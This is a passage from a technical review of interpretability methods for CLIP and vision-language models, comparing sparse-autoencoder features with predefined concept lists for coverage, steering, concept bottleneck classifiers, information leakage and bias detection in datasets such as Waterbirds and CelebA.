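A feature can respond to images and text without meaning the same thing in both. Two studies from 2026 examined this in models that generate text about images, not in CLIP.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 features of an SAE trained on LLaVA-NeXT. For each feature, a larger model described what the images that activated it most strongly had in common, and did the same for texts. The researchers found 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal concepts. A concept counted as multimodal if its two descriptions had a similarity above 0.8 as measured by both CLIP and a similar model. The multimodal count depends heavily on this threshold, rising to 223 at 0.7 and falling to 23 at 0.9.

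Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, tried to improve the agreement in Qwen2.5-VL. Their SAE groups image patches into regions and penalises features that spread over several regions. At layer 5, the share of multimodal features with consistent meanings rose from 29.4% to 33.7%, and it also rose at the other three layers they tested.

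But fewer features were multimodal. At layer 10, their share of the features that could be described fell from 77% to 48%. Multiplying the two rates shows that features with a consistent meaning in both modalities fell from about 25% of the total to 18%. By this measure, the new method was slightly better at layer 5 and worse at the other three layers. One of its features responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire", so activation on both images and text is weak evidence of a shared concept.

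### If a concept is a curve, two runs can both be right

All these tests treat a concept as a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts are instead curves or curved surfaces (manifolds). Colour is one example, because hues change gradually and eventually return to the starting hue.

Suppose CLIP arranged hues in a circle. One SAE might place four features around it at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another might place them at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Both can rebuild every hue exactly with no more than two active features. Yet each feature's closest match in the other run is 45 degrees away, so the stability is only 0.71. The features would probably get different names too, although neither set is wrong.

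Bhalla and Fel call this tiling, because each feature covers one part of the curve. An SAE can also capture a curve with a small, fixed group of features that span the space containing it. Many different groups can span the same space, so here too, separate runs can learn different features. They call the intermediate case dilution, in which many overlapping features jointly represent the curve and no compact group covers it.

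The evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where the study found curved arrangements for days of the week, temperatures, ages and colours. Moving the model's activations gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed its output just as gradually, so the curve affects what the model does. The SAEs trained in the study mostly diluted such curves. For years, some features responded to a particular final digit and others to a decade. CLIP presumably represents gradual properties such as colour and brightness too, but the study did not test this.

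This is a good reason not to treat every mismatch as an error. It is a less convincing explanation for the rare features in SigLIP2, whose similarity averaged at most 0.05. In the colour example, the score can't fall below 0.71, though more complicated surfaces could produce lower scores. ConSDL also improved agreement between runs by changing how the SAE learns, which suggests that some of the disagreement was avoidable.

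If tiling were the main cause, the group of features covering a concept should come back in another run even when the individual features don't. In a related test on CLIP, Choi and colleagues grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and checked whether other runs put similar numbers of features in each group. The rank correlation of group sizes was 0.95 for ConSDL but 0.22 for a Matryoshka SAE, so the Matryoshka runs divided their features quite differently. This is some evidence against tiling as the main cause, but it isn't decisive. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that features on the same curve need not point in similar directions, so grouping them by direction could miss the pattern.

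### What recurrence leaves of "natural"

It makes more sense to call a single feature natural than a whole SAE. A "red" feature that returns with new seeds, other images and a different dictionary size probably reflects something in CLIP. A yak feature that appears once may still be useful for finding yaks, but its appearance was partly luck, and its absence from another run isn't evidence that CLIP doesn't represent yaks. Someone who wants to rely on discovered features could train several SAEs and report how often each feature comes back. This multiplies the training compute, and relying only on features that recur would discard some good tilings of curved concepts.

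A fixed vocabulary passes the seed test automatically, because its dictionary vectors aren't learned. SpLiCE uses the same embedding for "snow" every time, and its weights can change only if the user changes the image, the penalty or the word list. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it isn't evidence that the words are natural units of CLIP, since a fixed list of random directions would also have a stability of 1.

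## Missing concepts, unexpected concepts and ways to combine the two approaches

An SAE may have no feature for a concept that a user needs, and a predefined list can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to include. Researchers have measured both kinds of omission, and some now combine the approaches by adding listed concepts to a trained SAE.

### How many listed concepts an SAE covers

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on ImageNet, using activations from layer 22 of CLIP's image encoder rather than the final embedding. They then checked how well it covered five concept lists. They used CLIP-Dissect to give every feature the best-matching name on a list, and counted a concept as covered if at least one feature received its name.

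| Concept list | Concepts | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96% |
| VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 3,445 | 73% |
| DECIDER | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 1,857 | 62% |
| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28% |

The SAE missed 27% of the concepts in the VLG-CBM list and 45% of those in the DECIDER list, even though both lists contain concepts related to ImageNet and the SAE was trained on the corresponding images. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that SAEs capture simple visual concepts well but don't reliably cover the concepts a user wants.

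That is probably right, but the percentages depend on how CLIP-Dissect assigns names as well as on what the SAE learned. Each feature gets only one name, so a concept looks missing if another name always fits slightly better. In a later experiment, the researchers kept the 30,000 best features and treated "trees", "building" and "canine" as missing. ImageNet includes more than 100 breeds of dog, so some of those features very likely responded to dogs but had received other names from the list, such as "medium sized dog".

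The count can also be too high, because every feature gets a name, however poor the match. If CLIP-Dissect assigned names at random, 65,536 features would cover about 96% of the 20,000 common words and nearly every word in the shorter lists. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has a good feature for each concept. Running the same count on an untrained SAE, as Klotz and colleagues did for their matching score, would give a fairer baseline.

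The low coverage of common words is not very informative either, since many of them describe nothing visible. The longer list also has three times as many covered words as the shorter one, though the percentage of its words that are covered is less than half as high.

### Features that have a name but can't steer a model

A feature may respond to a concept without letting the user control it. To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues connected their SAE to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's activations. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, set one feature to a high value and asked it to describe the image in one word. They defined the feature's steerability as the similarity between that word and the feature's name, and its interpretability as CLIP-Dissect's score for the match between the name and the feature's activations.

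The table divides the features according to whether they scored above or below the average on each measure.

| | Steerability below average | Steerability above average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability below average | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Interpretability above average | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 18.8% of features were above average on both measures. Many features would fail this test even in an excellent SAE, because the cut-offs are averages. About 17% would pass if the two scores were unrelated, so a well-matched name barely predicts whether a feature can steer LLaVA.

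The appendix uses a more meaningful cut-off for steerability, the average score of CLIP's own units without an SAE. About 73% of features steered LLaVA better than the average CLIP unit, and 29.1% passed both tests.

A feature's steerability score also depends on its name. LLaVA answered "circle" for a feature named "stone circle" and "cookie" for one named "chocolate syrup". A one-word answer can't fully match a two-word name. A feature with the wrong name gets a low score even if it reliably steers LLaVA towards something else.

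The paper describes the features that scored low on both interpretability and steerability as largely inactive, but removing one of them increased the reconstruction error about 11 times as much as removing a feature with high interpretability and low steerability. Features without a good name evidently hold much of the information in CLIP's activations, so a list of well-named features can leave out much of what CLIP represents.

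### Concepts that nobody listed

*ConceptScope* (2025) describes building a concept set by hand as labour-intensive, subjective and "prone to omission". Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used SAEs to look for what such lists omit. They trained TopK SAEs with 30,000 features on the output of CLIP's last transformer block, just before the projection that produces the final embedding. They then calculated how much each feature contributes to the match between an image and a caption:

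$$R_k=a_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k}$$

Here $y$ is the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings, and $a_k$ is the feature's activation. The relevance $R_k$ estimates how much $y$ would fall if the feature were switched off.

This differs from comparing the feature with the caption directly. The earlier picture was at (0.8, 0.6), with "dog" at (1, 0) and "snow" at (0, 1). If we ignore CLIP's last layers, the relevance for the caption "dog" is 0.29 for the dog feature and −0.29 for the snow feature. A direct comparison gives snow a score of zero because its vector is at right angles to the caption, but snow still lowers the match by turning the embedding away from "dog". The relevance is only a local estimate. Switching off snow would actually raise the similarity by 0.2, and switching off dog would lower it by 0.8.

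CLIP's scores fell faster when Dreyer and colleagues switched off features in order of relevance than by activation alone. In the two largest models, some strongly active features seemed to contribute nothing to the match, or even to reduce it. A list of the most active features in an image can therefore be a poor explanation of CLIP's prediction.

To find mistakes, the researchers first measured each feature's relevance on images that belonged to an ImageNet class. They then took images from other classes that matched the class name well, and flagged features whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above normal. For the bird class "crane", for example, a feature for construction machines would stand out. They reviewed the flagged features by hand and grouped the problems by cause.

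The table shows the number of cases and how much better CLIP separated the right images from the misleading ones when captions were more detailed. The measure is AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Cause of the mistake | Cases | Change in AUROC with better captions |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
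| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.005 |

The 57 spurious correlations may include 50 that earlier researchers had already found, so the number of new ones is unclear. Still, nobody could realistically list all these mistakes in advance for 1,000 classes. The SAE grouped the misleading images under a shared feature, which gave reviewers a pattern to examine. The search also needed class labels and human judgement, and the study did not test whether reviewers would have found the same patterns by browsing the misclassified images.

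Dreyer and colleagues also looked for strongly active features that matched none of the category names in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They found features for clip art, video game renderings, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0". These features are unexpected only when compared with a list of category names. SpLiCE takes its vocabulary from web captions, which may well mention clip art and watermarks, so the result is better evidence against narrow concept lists than against large, general ones.

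Missing a concept can matter a great deal in medicine. Dreyer and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier on embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Two of the classifier's most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds, and it used redness as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

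They then used one of these features to fix the problem. They took the average embedding of images on which it was strongly active, subtracted the average for images on which it was weakly active, and used the difference as the direction for redness. Adding random amounts of this direction to the training embeddings made redness a less reliable clue. Making the test images redder now reduced accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. The direction works much like a concept activation vector, except that they chose the example images by the SAE feature's activation, so nobody had to label them for redness.

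### Rediscovering categories without their labels

Measuring how well a method finds unexpected concepts is hard because there is no list of correct answers to compare against. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Beattie and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether SAEs could rediscover categories that people had already labelled, using the labels only to evaluate the features.

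The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on ImageNet image patches, as represented by DINOv3 rather than CLIP. DINOv3 is a vision model trained without captions. The researchers then looked for features that matched the 150 categories in ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. They counted a category as covered if its best feature had an average precision of at least 0.3.

| Method | Coverage of ADE20K categories | Precision of the 16 most strongly activated patches |
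|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | 45.0% | 80.8% |
| Standard SAE | 41.7% | 74.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 7.9% | 61.2% |
| k-means clustering | 2.6% | 79.5% |

The SAEs rediscovered far more categories than the two older methods, one based on the main directions of variation and the other on clustering. Clustering did almost as well as the Matryoshka SAE on the most strongly activated patches, but it covered very few categories.

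The 45% coverage and the 96% for Broden come from very different tests. Stevens and colleagues required a feature to detect the category in labelled images, while Kulkarni and colleagues required only that a feature be given the concept's name. The models also differ, so the stricter test may not explain the whole gap.

Like the earlier bird results on DINOv2, this result supports natural concept emergence more strongly than a similar result on CLIP would, because no captions were involved. However, the researchers used the ADE20K labels to choose the best feature for each category. Someone looking for unknown concepts would have to browse the features without labels.

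The method did better on a narrower collection. After training on 56,300 unlabelled pictures of fish, a Matryoshka SAE covered nine of ten labelled body parts, including the head, eye and dorsal fin. Parts that appeared in fewer patches were harder to rediscover. Stevens and colleagues suggest using more data or targeted sampling for rare structures, but targeted sampling requires some idea of what to look for.

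They describe their work as validating SAEs as a tool, not as a biological discovery. They also cite an argument that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. The coverage experiments support this division, although users often want to do both.

### Adding a list to a trained SAE

Kulkarni and colleagues propose a concept bottleneck SAE, which keeps the better features of an SAE and adds units for the concepts it lacks. They build it as follows:

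1. They train an ordinary SAE and score every feature for interpretability and steerability.
2. They add the two scores together and delete the features with the lowest totals, which leaves 30,000 of the original 65,536.
3. They use CLIP-Dissect to find which concepts on the user's list have no match among the remaining features.
4. They add one unit for each missing concept and train only these new units, leaving the old features unchanged.

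For the VLG-CBM list, they added about 2,170 units. The full SAE had lacked only 1,284 of the listed concepts, so the method itself seems to have created nearly 900 of the gaps that the new units fill, by deleting the only features that matched those concepts.

The combined model rebuilds an activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat x=b+\sum_{k\in K}a_k d_k+\sum_{j\in T}c_j u_j$$

where $K$ contains the features it kept and $T$ contains the five most active new units for the image. Each new unit has an activation $c_j$ and its own dictionary vector $u_j$. Three losses train the new units.

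The reconstruction loss is the usual squared error. It encourages the new units to restore information that the deleted features used to carry.

The interpretability loss makes each unit's activations across a batch of images resemble CLIP's scores for its concept. It cubes both sets of numbers before taking their cosine similarity, so an image with twice the score counts eight times as much. This loss changes only the part of the new units that computes their activations.

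The steerability loss feeds $\hat x$ back into the new units and compares the resulting activations with the same CLIP scores. If the "snow" unit has added snow to the reconstruction, it should detect snow there. This loss changes only the new units' dictionary vectors. It doesn't involve LLaVA, so the same approach can also be used with other models.

As in a label-free concept bottleneck model, CLIP supplies the scores, so the new units need a predefined list but not a concept dataset.

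Adding a unit doesn't necessarily separate its concept from the old features. Suppose the SAE has a merged feature for dogs in snow, and the user adds "snow". The new unit can learn to detect snow, but the merged feature will still contain some snow too, so switching off the new unit may leave much of the snow in the embedding. The experiments didn't test this, because they only switched concepts on, starting from a blank image or from no other active features.

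### Where the improvement comes from

Kulkarni and colleagues report that their method improves interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%, averaged over three models. The steerability average seems to contain a mistake. For a version of LLaVA that uses DINOv2, they report a gain of 14.0%, but its scores rose from 0.179 to 0.192 and from 0.177 to 0.189, or about 7%. Correcting this lowers the average to about 12.2%. The steerability gain ranges from 27.5% for LLaVA with CLIP to 2.1% for UnCLIP, which generates images.

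The next table shows what each part contributes for LLaVA with CLIP. Both steerability tests activate one unit strongly, but one sets all the other units to zero and the other gives them the values they have for a white image.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability, other units at zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
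| Features kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New units for listed concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Combined model | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |
| Listed concepts only, without an SAE | 0.308 | 0.238 | 0.232 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from deleting features. The remaining features already averaged 0.238 for interpretability, and adding the new units raised the average only to 0.244 and slightly lowered steerability. The old features didn't improve individually; their average rose because the researchers had removed those that scored lowest on the same two measures.

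The new units are still useful. They give the user a way to control each missing concept, and they steer LLaVA better than the average feature in the original SAE. They may also help preserve information. Using the rebuilt activations and no labelled examples, the researchers classified ImageNet pictures with 73.8% accuracy, almost the same as the original SAE's 74.1%.

The new units' high interpretability is less impressive than it looks because training and evaluation use nearly the same signal. The units are trained to activate according to CLIP's image-text scores, and CLIP-Dissect then gives higher ratings to units whose activations resemble such scores. Kulkarni and colleagues reduce this problem by using a smaller CLIP for training and a larger one for evaluation.

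The combined model also scored 50% to 58% higher than the original SAE each time the evaluation was repeated with other image-text models, including SigLIP, SigLIP2 and Perception Encoder, so the result doesn't depend on one version of CLIP. But all these models learn to match images with text and may share some mistakes. If they all tend to confuse "striped" with "not striped", for example, agreement among them won't reveal it. Testing the units on images with human labels would be more convincing.

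The monosemanticity score is a partial check because it doesn't use concept names. It rose by an average of only 8.6% across the three models, compared with 56% for the CLIP-Dissect score. The reported 32.1% is the average of these two gains. Even the 8.6% gain is hard to interpret, since Klotz and colleagues found that average monosemanticity hardly distinguishes trained SAEs from untrained ones.

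The model in the last row of the table, which has units only for the listed concepts, had higher interpretability than the combined model and steered LLaVA better than the original SAE did. Someone who knows exactly which concepts they need may therefore not need an SAE. Adding the SAE's features improves steering somewhat and gives a chance of finding concepts that aren't on the list.

Having a unit for a concept also doesn't guarantee that the unit can steer a model toward it. When the researchers activated the new "canine" unit, LLaVA's answer was "computer". Steerability scores for LLaVA and UnCLIP were also almost uncorrelated (0.06) across 1,329 concepts that had new units for both, so a user would have to test each concept in the model they want to steer.

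### Other ways to combine lists and discovery

Some methods discover concepts first and then select from them. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), for instance, has a language model score the discovered concepts and drops the weak ones before classification. This can remove unhelpful concepts but can't add ones that the SAE missed.

Other methods include the user's concepts during training. G-SAE adds an objective that encourages each feature to represent a single concept, but Peirone and colleagues point out that it needs correct concept labels. AlignSAE, developed for language models at about the same time as the concept bottleneck SAE, keeps the ordinary features and adds a loss that pushes them away from the features for the user's concepts. This could reduce the overlap in the snow example, where the new unit and an old feature both represent snow.

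*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order that Kulkarni and colleagues use. It first trains units for the listed concepts, then trains 36 free features to reconstruct what those units leave out. A vision-language model marks whether each concept is present in a training image, and a segmentation model marks where it is. People don't have to label the images, but the method still creates a concept dataset, and its labels may contain the models' mistakes.

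The location labels seem to keep background content out of the listed concepts. Ding and colleagues trained units for facial concepts on celebrity photographs, using the image classifier ResNet-18, and checked which parts of the picture the units could reconstruct. At one layer, the reconstruction error was 1.47 times as high for the background as for the face. The ratio was 1.02 for an older method that learned from the presence of concepts but not their location. These tests used early layers, where activations still correspond to places in the image, so the approach wouldn't work on CLIP's final embedding.

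Ding and colleagues also claim that adding listed concepts doesn't reduce the ability of the free features to discover new ones. Their evidence is four free features that they found by manual search, each shown with the eight images that activated it most strongly. These examples show that some discovery remains possible. To measure any reduction, they would have to train the same number of free features without the list and compare how many recognisable concepts each version finds.

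## Using the concepts to classify images and find biases

People usually extract concepts from CLIP for a practical purpose, such as building a classifier whose decisions can be explained or checking whether a classifier or dataset relies on something it shouldn't, like the background of a photograph. Researchers have used both SAE features and predefined concepts for these tasks.

### A linear classifier on SAE features

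Rao and colleagues turn an SAE into a concept bottleneck model, which they call DN-CBM, by putting a linear classifier on top of it. CLIP embeds the image, the SAE computes the activations $a_k$, and the score for class $y$ is

$$s_y=\sum_k v_{yk}\,a_k$$

The weights $v_{yk}$ are learned from labelled images of the classes, and an L1 penalty pushes many of them to zero. The SAE and its feature names stay the same for every task, so a new task only needs new weights. Each product $v_{yk}a_k$ is one feature's contribution to the score, and the largest contributions serve as the explanation. For two photographs of junkyards, "corrosion" contributed most, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other.

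The table shows the accuracy of DN-CBM and three other methods with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The other methods (label-free CBM, LaBo and CDM) use concept lists written for the task. The first row is an ordinary linear classifier on the CLIP embedding, with no concepts. Places365 is a collection of scenes, and CIFAR10 is similar to CIFAR100 but has 10 classes.

| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
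|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no concepts | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| LaBo | 68.9% | – | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| CDM | 72.2% | 52.7% | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| DN-CBM, one SAE for all tasks | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| DN-CBM, best SAE for each task | 73.2% | 53.9% | 88.6% | 69.2% |

DN-CBM comes close to the ordinary classifier on ImageNet and matches it on Places365, although nobody chose its concepts for either task. LaBo is ahead on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 unless DN-CBM is allowed to choose a different SAE for each task, which loses some of the benefit of discovering concepts only once. The differences shrink with larger versions of CLIP. DN-CBM leads on all four datasets with ViT-B/16, but with ViT-L/14 it is slightly behind LaBo on ImageNet (83.6% against 84.0%) and CDM on CIFAR100 (86.0% against 86.4%).

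The shared SAE also depends partly on the tasks. Rao and colleagues trained many SAEs and chose the one whose rebuilt embeddings classified ImageNet pictures best, so ImageNet's labels influenced the choice.

### Filtering discovered concepts with language models

A method from January 2026, PCBM-ReD, uses an SAE to suggest concepts and language models to select them. *Concepts from Representations* describes the following steps:

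1. Train an SAE on CLIP embeddings of the task's own training images.
2. For each feature, have a multimodal model describe the 20 images that activate it most strongly. A language model then turns the descriptions into ten candidate concepts.
3. Have the language model score each candidate from 1 to 10, and keep those above 6. The prompt asks for concepts that are visible and help to tell the classes apart, and it discourages shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds.
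4. Build the final list one concept at a time, always adding the concept whose text embedding most improves the reconstruction of the images. Skip any concept that is a linear combination of those already on the list.

The SAE plays no further part after this. The method writes each image embedding as a weighted sum of the text embeddings $t_j$ on the list, discards whatever the sum fails to capture, and trains a linear classifier on the result:

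$$\hat z=\sum_j w_j t_j,\qquad s_y=u_y\cdot\hat z=\sum_j w_j\,(u_y\cdot t_j)$$

where $u_y$ holds the classifier's weights for class $y$, leaving out a constant. PCBM-ReD is therefore closer to SpLiCE than to DN-CBM, except that an SAE and two language models wrote the vocabulary. Its weights can also be negative, unlike SpLiCE's.

With ViT-L/14, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% on 11 image collections, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier without concepts and 85.7% for LaBo. The next table shows its results with ResNet-50, including those on CUB's bird photographs. VLG-CBM is a 2024 bottleneck that uses vision-language models to guide the training of its concept units.

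| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no concepts | 88.8% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| CDM | 86.5% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| DN-CBM | 87.6% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |

DN-CBM does relatively poorly on birds. This fits Rao and colleagues' report that their SAE lacked very specific concepts, such as parts of a bird's body. PCBM-ReD trains its SAE on the bird photographs themselves, which may help, but something else could also explain its accuracy.

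### Why high accuracy isn't enough

As the earlier result with random words suggests, a bottleneck can classify well even if its concepts are irrelevant. Their scores may carry other information from the embedding, which researchers call information leakage. For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the second coordinate measures snow. The concept list contains only "teapot", at (0.6, 0.8), and "violin", at (0.8, −0.6). A picture at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 for teapot and 0.28 for violin. The classifier can then compute

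$$0.8\times 0.96-0.6\times 0.28=0.6$$

which is exactly the amount of snow. The same two weights work for every picture. So a classifier that needs to detect snow can do it with two unrelated concepts, and its explanations will mention teapots and violins.

The same thing can happen with SAE features. If $u_y$ holds the weights of a linear classifier that works on the rebuilt embedding, its score is

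$$u_y\cdot\hat x=u_y\cdot b+\sum_k a_k\,(u_y\cdot d_k)$$

A classifier on the features can produce the same scores, up to a constant, by setting $v_{yk}=u_y\cdot d_k$. The more accurately the SAE rebuilds embeddings, the closer this classifier can get to the accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the features respond to. A strong penalty on the weights would limit this, but the settings that Rao and colleagues tried included having no penalty. They also counted how many features it takes to reach 90% of a class's score, and found that accepting a small loss of accuracy made this number very low on average. This count is better evidence than accuracy alone, because leakage is harder with few features.

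Leakage is a more serious problem for PCBM-ReD. The method chooses the best number of active concepts per image for each task, but it only considers values from 650 up. A ViT-L/14 embedding has 768 numbers, so 650 independent text embeddings can reproduce nearly all of it. Without any labelled examples, ImageNet accuracy is 72.89% with the rebuilt embeddings and 72.90% with the originals. The classifier therefore receives almost the original embedding, and we should expect it to perform like a classifier that uses the original.

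The explanations give some reason for doubt. For a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, the three most important concepts included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", which doesn't describe the breed. Another was "an animal with a black-tipped tail", and the same concept ranked first for a cockerel.

*Concepts from Representations* offers other evidence for its concepts. In one study, 39 volunteers generally rated its explanations above LaBo's, except for food. All the images were correctly classified, so the study couldn't show whether the explanations help people notice errors. The paper also reports that accuracy is already reasonable at 50 concepts and almost stops improving at 300. At these sizes, the discovered concepts did better than lists from a language model or from WordNet, a dictionary database. A comparison with random words at 50 concepts would be more informative,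 especially if every method could use only a few concepts per image.

The filter against backgrounds can also mislead. If the language model removes "water" from the list, the remaining concepts can still reproduce the direction for water, just as "teapot" and "violin" reproduced the direction for snow. The classifier may then still rely on water even though no explanation mentions it. To find out whether a classifier depends on a concept, researchers have to change that concept and check whether the classifier's output changes.

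### Removing backgrounds from a bird classifier

Rao and colleagues ran such a test on a version of Waterbirds in which the training photographs show every landbird against land and every waterbird against water. The test photographs also include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so a classifier that relies on the background will make mistakes.

They trained a linear classifier on the SAE features and kept only the five largest weights for each class. The landbird features were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and the waterbird features were named "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The researchers decided that five of the ten names described birds. They then tested the classifier with only those five features, and again with only the other five.

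| Features used | All photographs | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 98.6% | 93.3% |
| Bird features only | 89.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| Other features only | 60.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% | 95.0% | 85.8% |

Keeping only the bird features made the classifier much better on unfamiliar backgrounds and slightly worse on familiar ones. With only the other features, it misclassified most birds on unfamiliar backgrounds, as we would expect if it was relying on forests and beaches. So the features' names were accurate enough for a person to use them to correct the classifier. Leakage is also a less likely explanation for the results because only ten features were in use.

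The correction was incomplete, as accuracy with only the bird features was still 20 points lower for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water. The "gull" and "ducks" features may still respond partly to water, since gulls and ducks usually appear near it in web photographs. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, citing a "plane" feature that activated for an airport terminal.

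Removing background concepts with SpLiCE gave a similar improvement for waterbirds on land (12 points, compared with 14 for the SAE). The classifiers differ, so the comparison isn't precise, but it suggests that discovering concepts has little advantage over predefining them when the researcher already suspects that the background is causing the bias.

In both cases, a person had to decide which concepts were legitimate reasons for a classification. Nothing in the SAE indicates that "gull" is a legitimate reason to call something a waterbird and "beach" is not. The decision was easy in this experiment because there were only ten features to sort and the researchers knew what was wrong with the dataset.

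### Testing a gender classifier

Zaigrajew and colleagues used their Matryoshka SAE to examine a single-layer classifier that predicts gender from CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs in CelebA. The classifier has an F1 score of about 0.99. They chose six named features ("bearded", "blondes", "black", "hair", "glasses" and "ginger") and compared each feature's activations with the classifier's predictions. "Bearded" was associated with men, "blondes" with women, and "glasses" somewhat with men.

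They then increased the activations of these three features, rebuilt the embedding and ran the classifier again. The predictions for one photograph of a woman and one of a man changed as expected. This test is more informative than the association alone, because a feature can be more common among men without affecting the classifier.

Two photographs seem like very little evidence, but for this type of classifier the number of photographs hardly matters. If the single layer is linear, it computes the probability of "female" as

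$$p=\sigma(u\cdot x+c)$$

where $u$ and $c$ are fixed and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Raising a feature's activation by $\delta$ adds $\delta d_k$ to the embedding, which changes the number inside the brackets by

$$\delta\,(u\cdot d_k)$$

This change is the same for every photograph, unless the procedure rescales the embedding afterwards. The sign of $u\cdot d_k$ therefore shows which way a feature pushes the prediction, and its size shows how strongly. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that the levels at which the probabilities flatten out help measure the strength of each association. Without rescaling, however, the flattening would come from $\sigma$, and any feature with an effect would eventually push the probability to 0 or 1.

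Instead of choosing six features, a researcher could also use the formula to calculate $u\cdot d_k$ for all 6,144 almost instantly and inspect the largest values, including those of features with no valid name. This would make better use of the SAE's ability to discover concepts than testing "glasses", which a predefined list could easily include. To test a single word, the researcher could replace $d_k$ with the word's text embedding, without needing an SAE.

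The SAE can measure how concepts influence the classification, but a person has to decide which influences are acceptable. A beard is good evidence that a celebrity is a man, so relying on it isn't obviously a bias. Relying on glasses or blonde hair is more questionable, because both are common among men and women.

Large changes to a feature may also produce unrealistic embeddings. In an image search demonstration, Zaigrajew and colleagues raised the "germany" feature of a picture of an Irish police vehicle from 0.3 to 20 and then 30. The original picture remained the closest match, and a German police vehicle moved into second place. Across the ImageNet validation set, this SAE produced only 21 activations above 15, so raising a feature to 20 or 30 tests how CLIP responds to values that real photographs almost never produce.

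### Looking for biases in a dataset

*ConceptScope* (October 2025) looks for biases in a dataset instead of in a classifier trained on it. Its SAE has 32,768 features and was trained on activations from CLIP's second-to-last layer for ImageNet images. These activations describe separate patches of an image, so they also show roughly where in the image a feature is active.

For each class, the method sorts features into three types. Target concepts are needed to recognise the class, such as the shell of a sea turtle. Context concepts appear with the class but aren't necessary, such as a beach. Bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually strong in images of the class.

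To identify target concepts, the method hides the part of the image where a feature is active and then hides everything else. If $P$ is CLIP's similarity between the image and the class name, the feature's score is the average over images of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(\text{whole image})}{P(\text{feature hidden})}+\frac{P(\text{only the feature})}{P(\text{whole image})}\right)$$

Suppose a picture of an albatross over the sea has a similarity of 0.28 to "albatross". The similarity falls to 0.20 with the bird hidden and is 0.27 with only the bird visible, so the bird feature scores (0.28/0.20 + 0.27/0.28) / 2 = 1.18. If the similarity stays at 0.28 with the sea hidden and is 0.20 with only the sea visible, the sea feature scores (0.28/0.28 + 0.20/0.28) / 2 = 0.86. The method treats features that score well above the class average as targets and the rest as context.

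CLIP may itself associate albatrosses with the sea, so the researchers pasted 100 albatrosses onto pictures of oceans and forests. CLIP did give the ocean versions a higher similarity to "albatross" (0.281 versus 0.252). But the seabird feature scored at least 1.05 on both backgrounds and the ocean feature at most 0.88, so the method still classified the ocean as context. The check is sensible but covers only one class.

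*ConceptScope* compares its method with three older ones on datasets with known biases, measuring how many of the ten highest-ranked images show the misleading attribute. Its method got all ten right on Waterbirds and CelebA, as did two of the older methods. On NICO++, a harder test that has versions with weaker and stronger biases, it scored 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best older method. The older methods train a classifier and study its mistakes, so they can miss a bias if the test images all share it.

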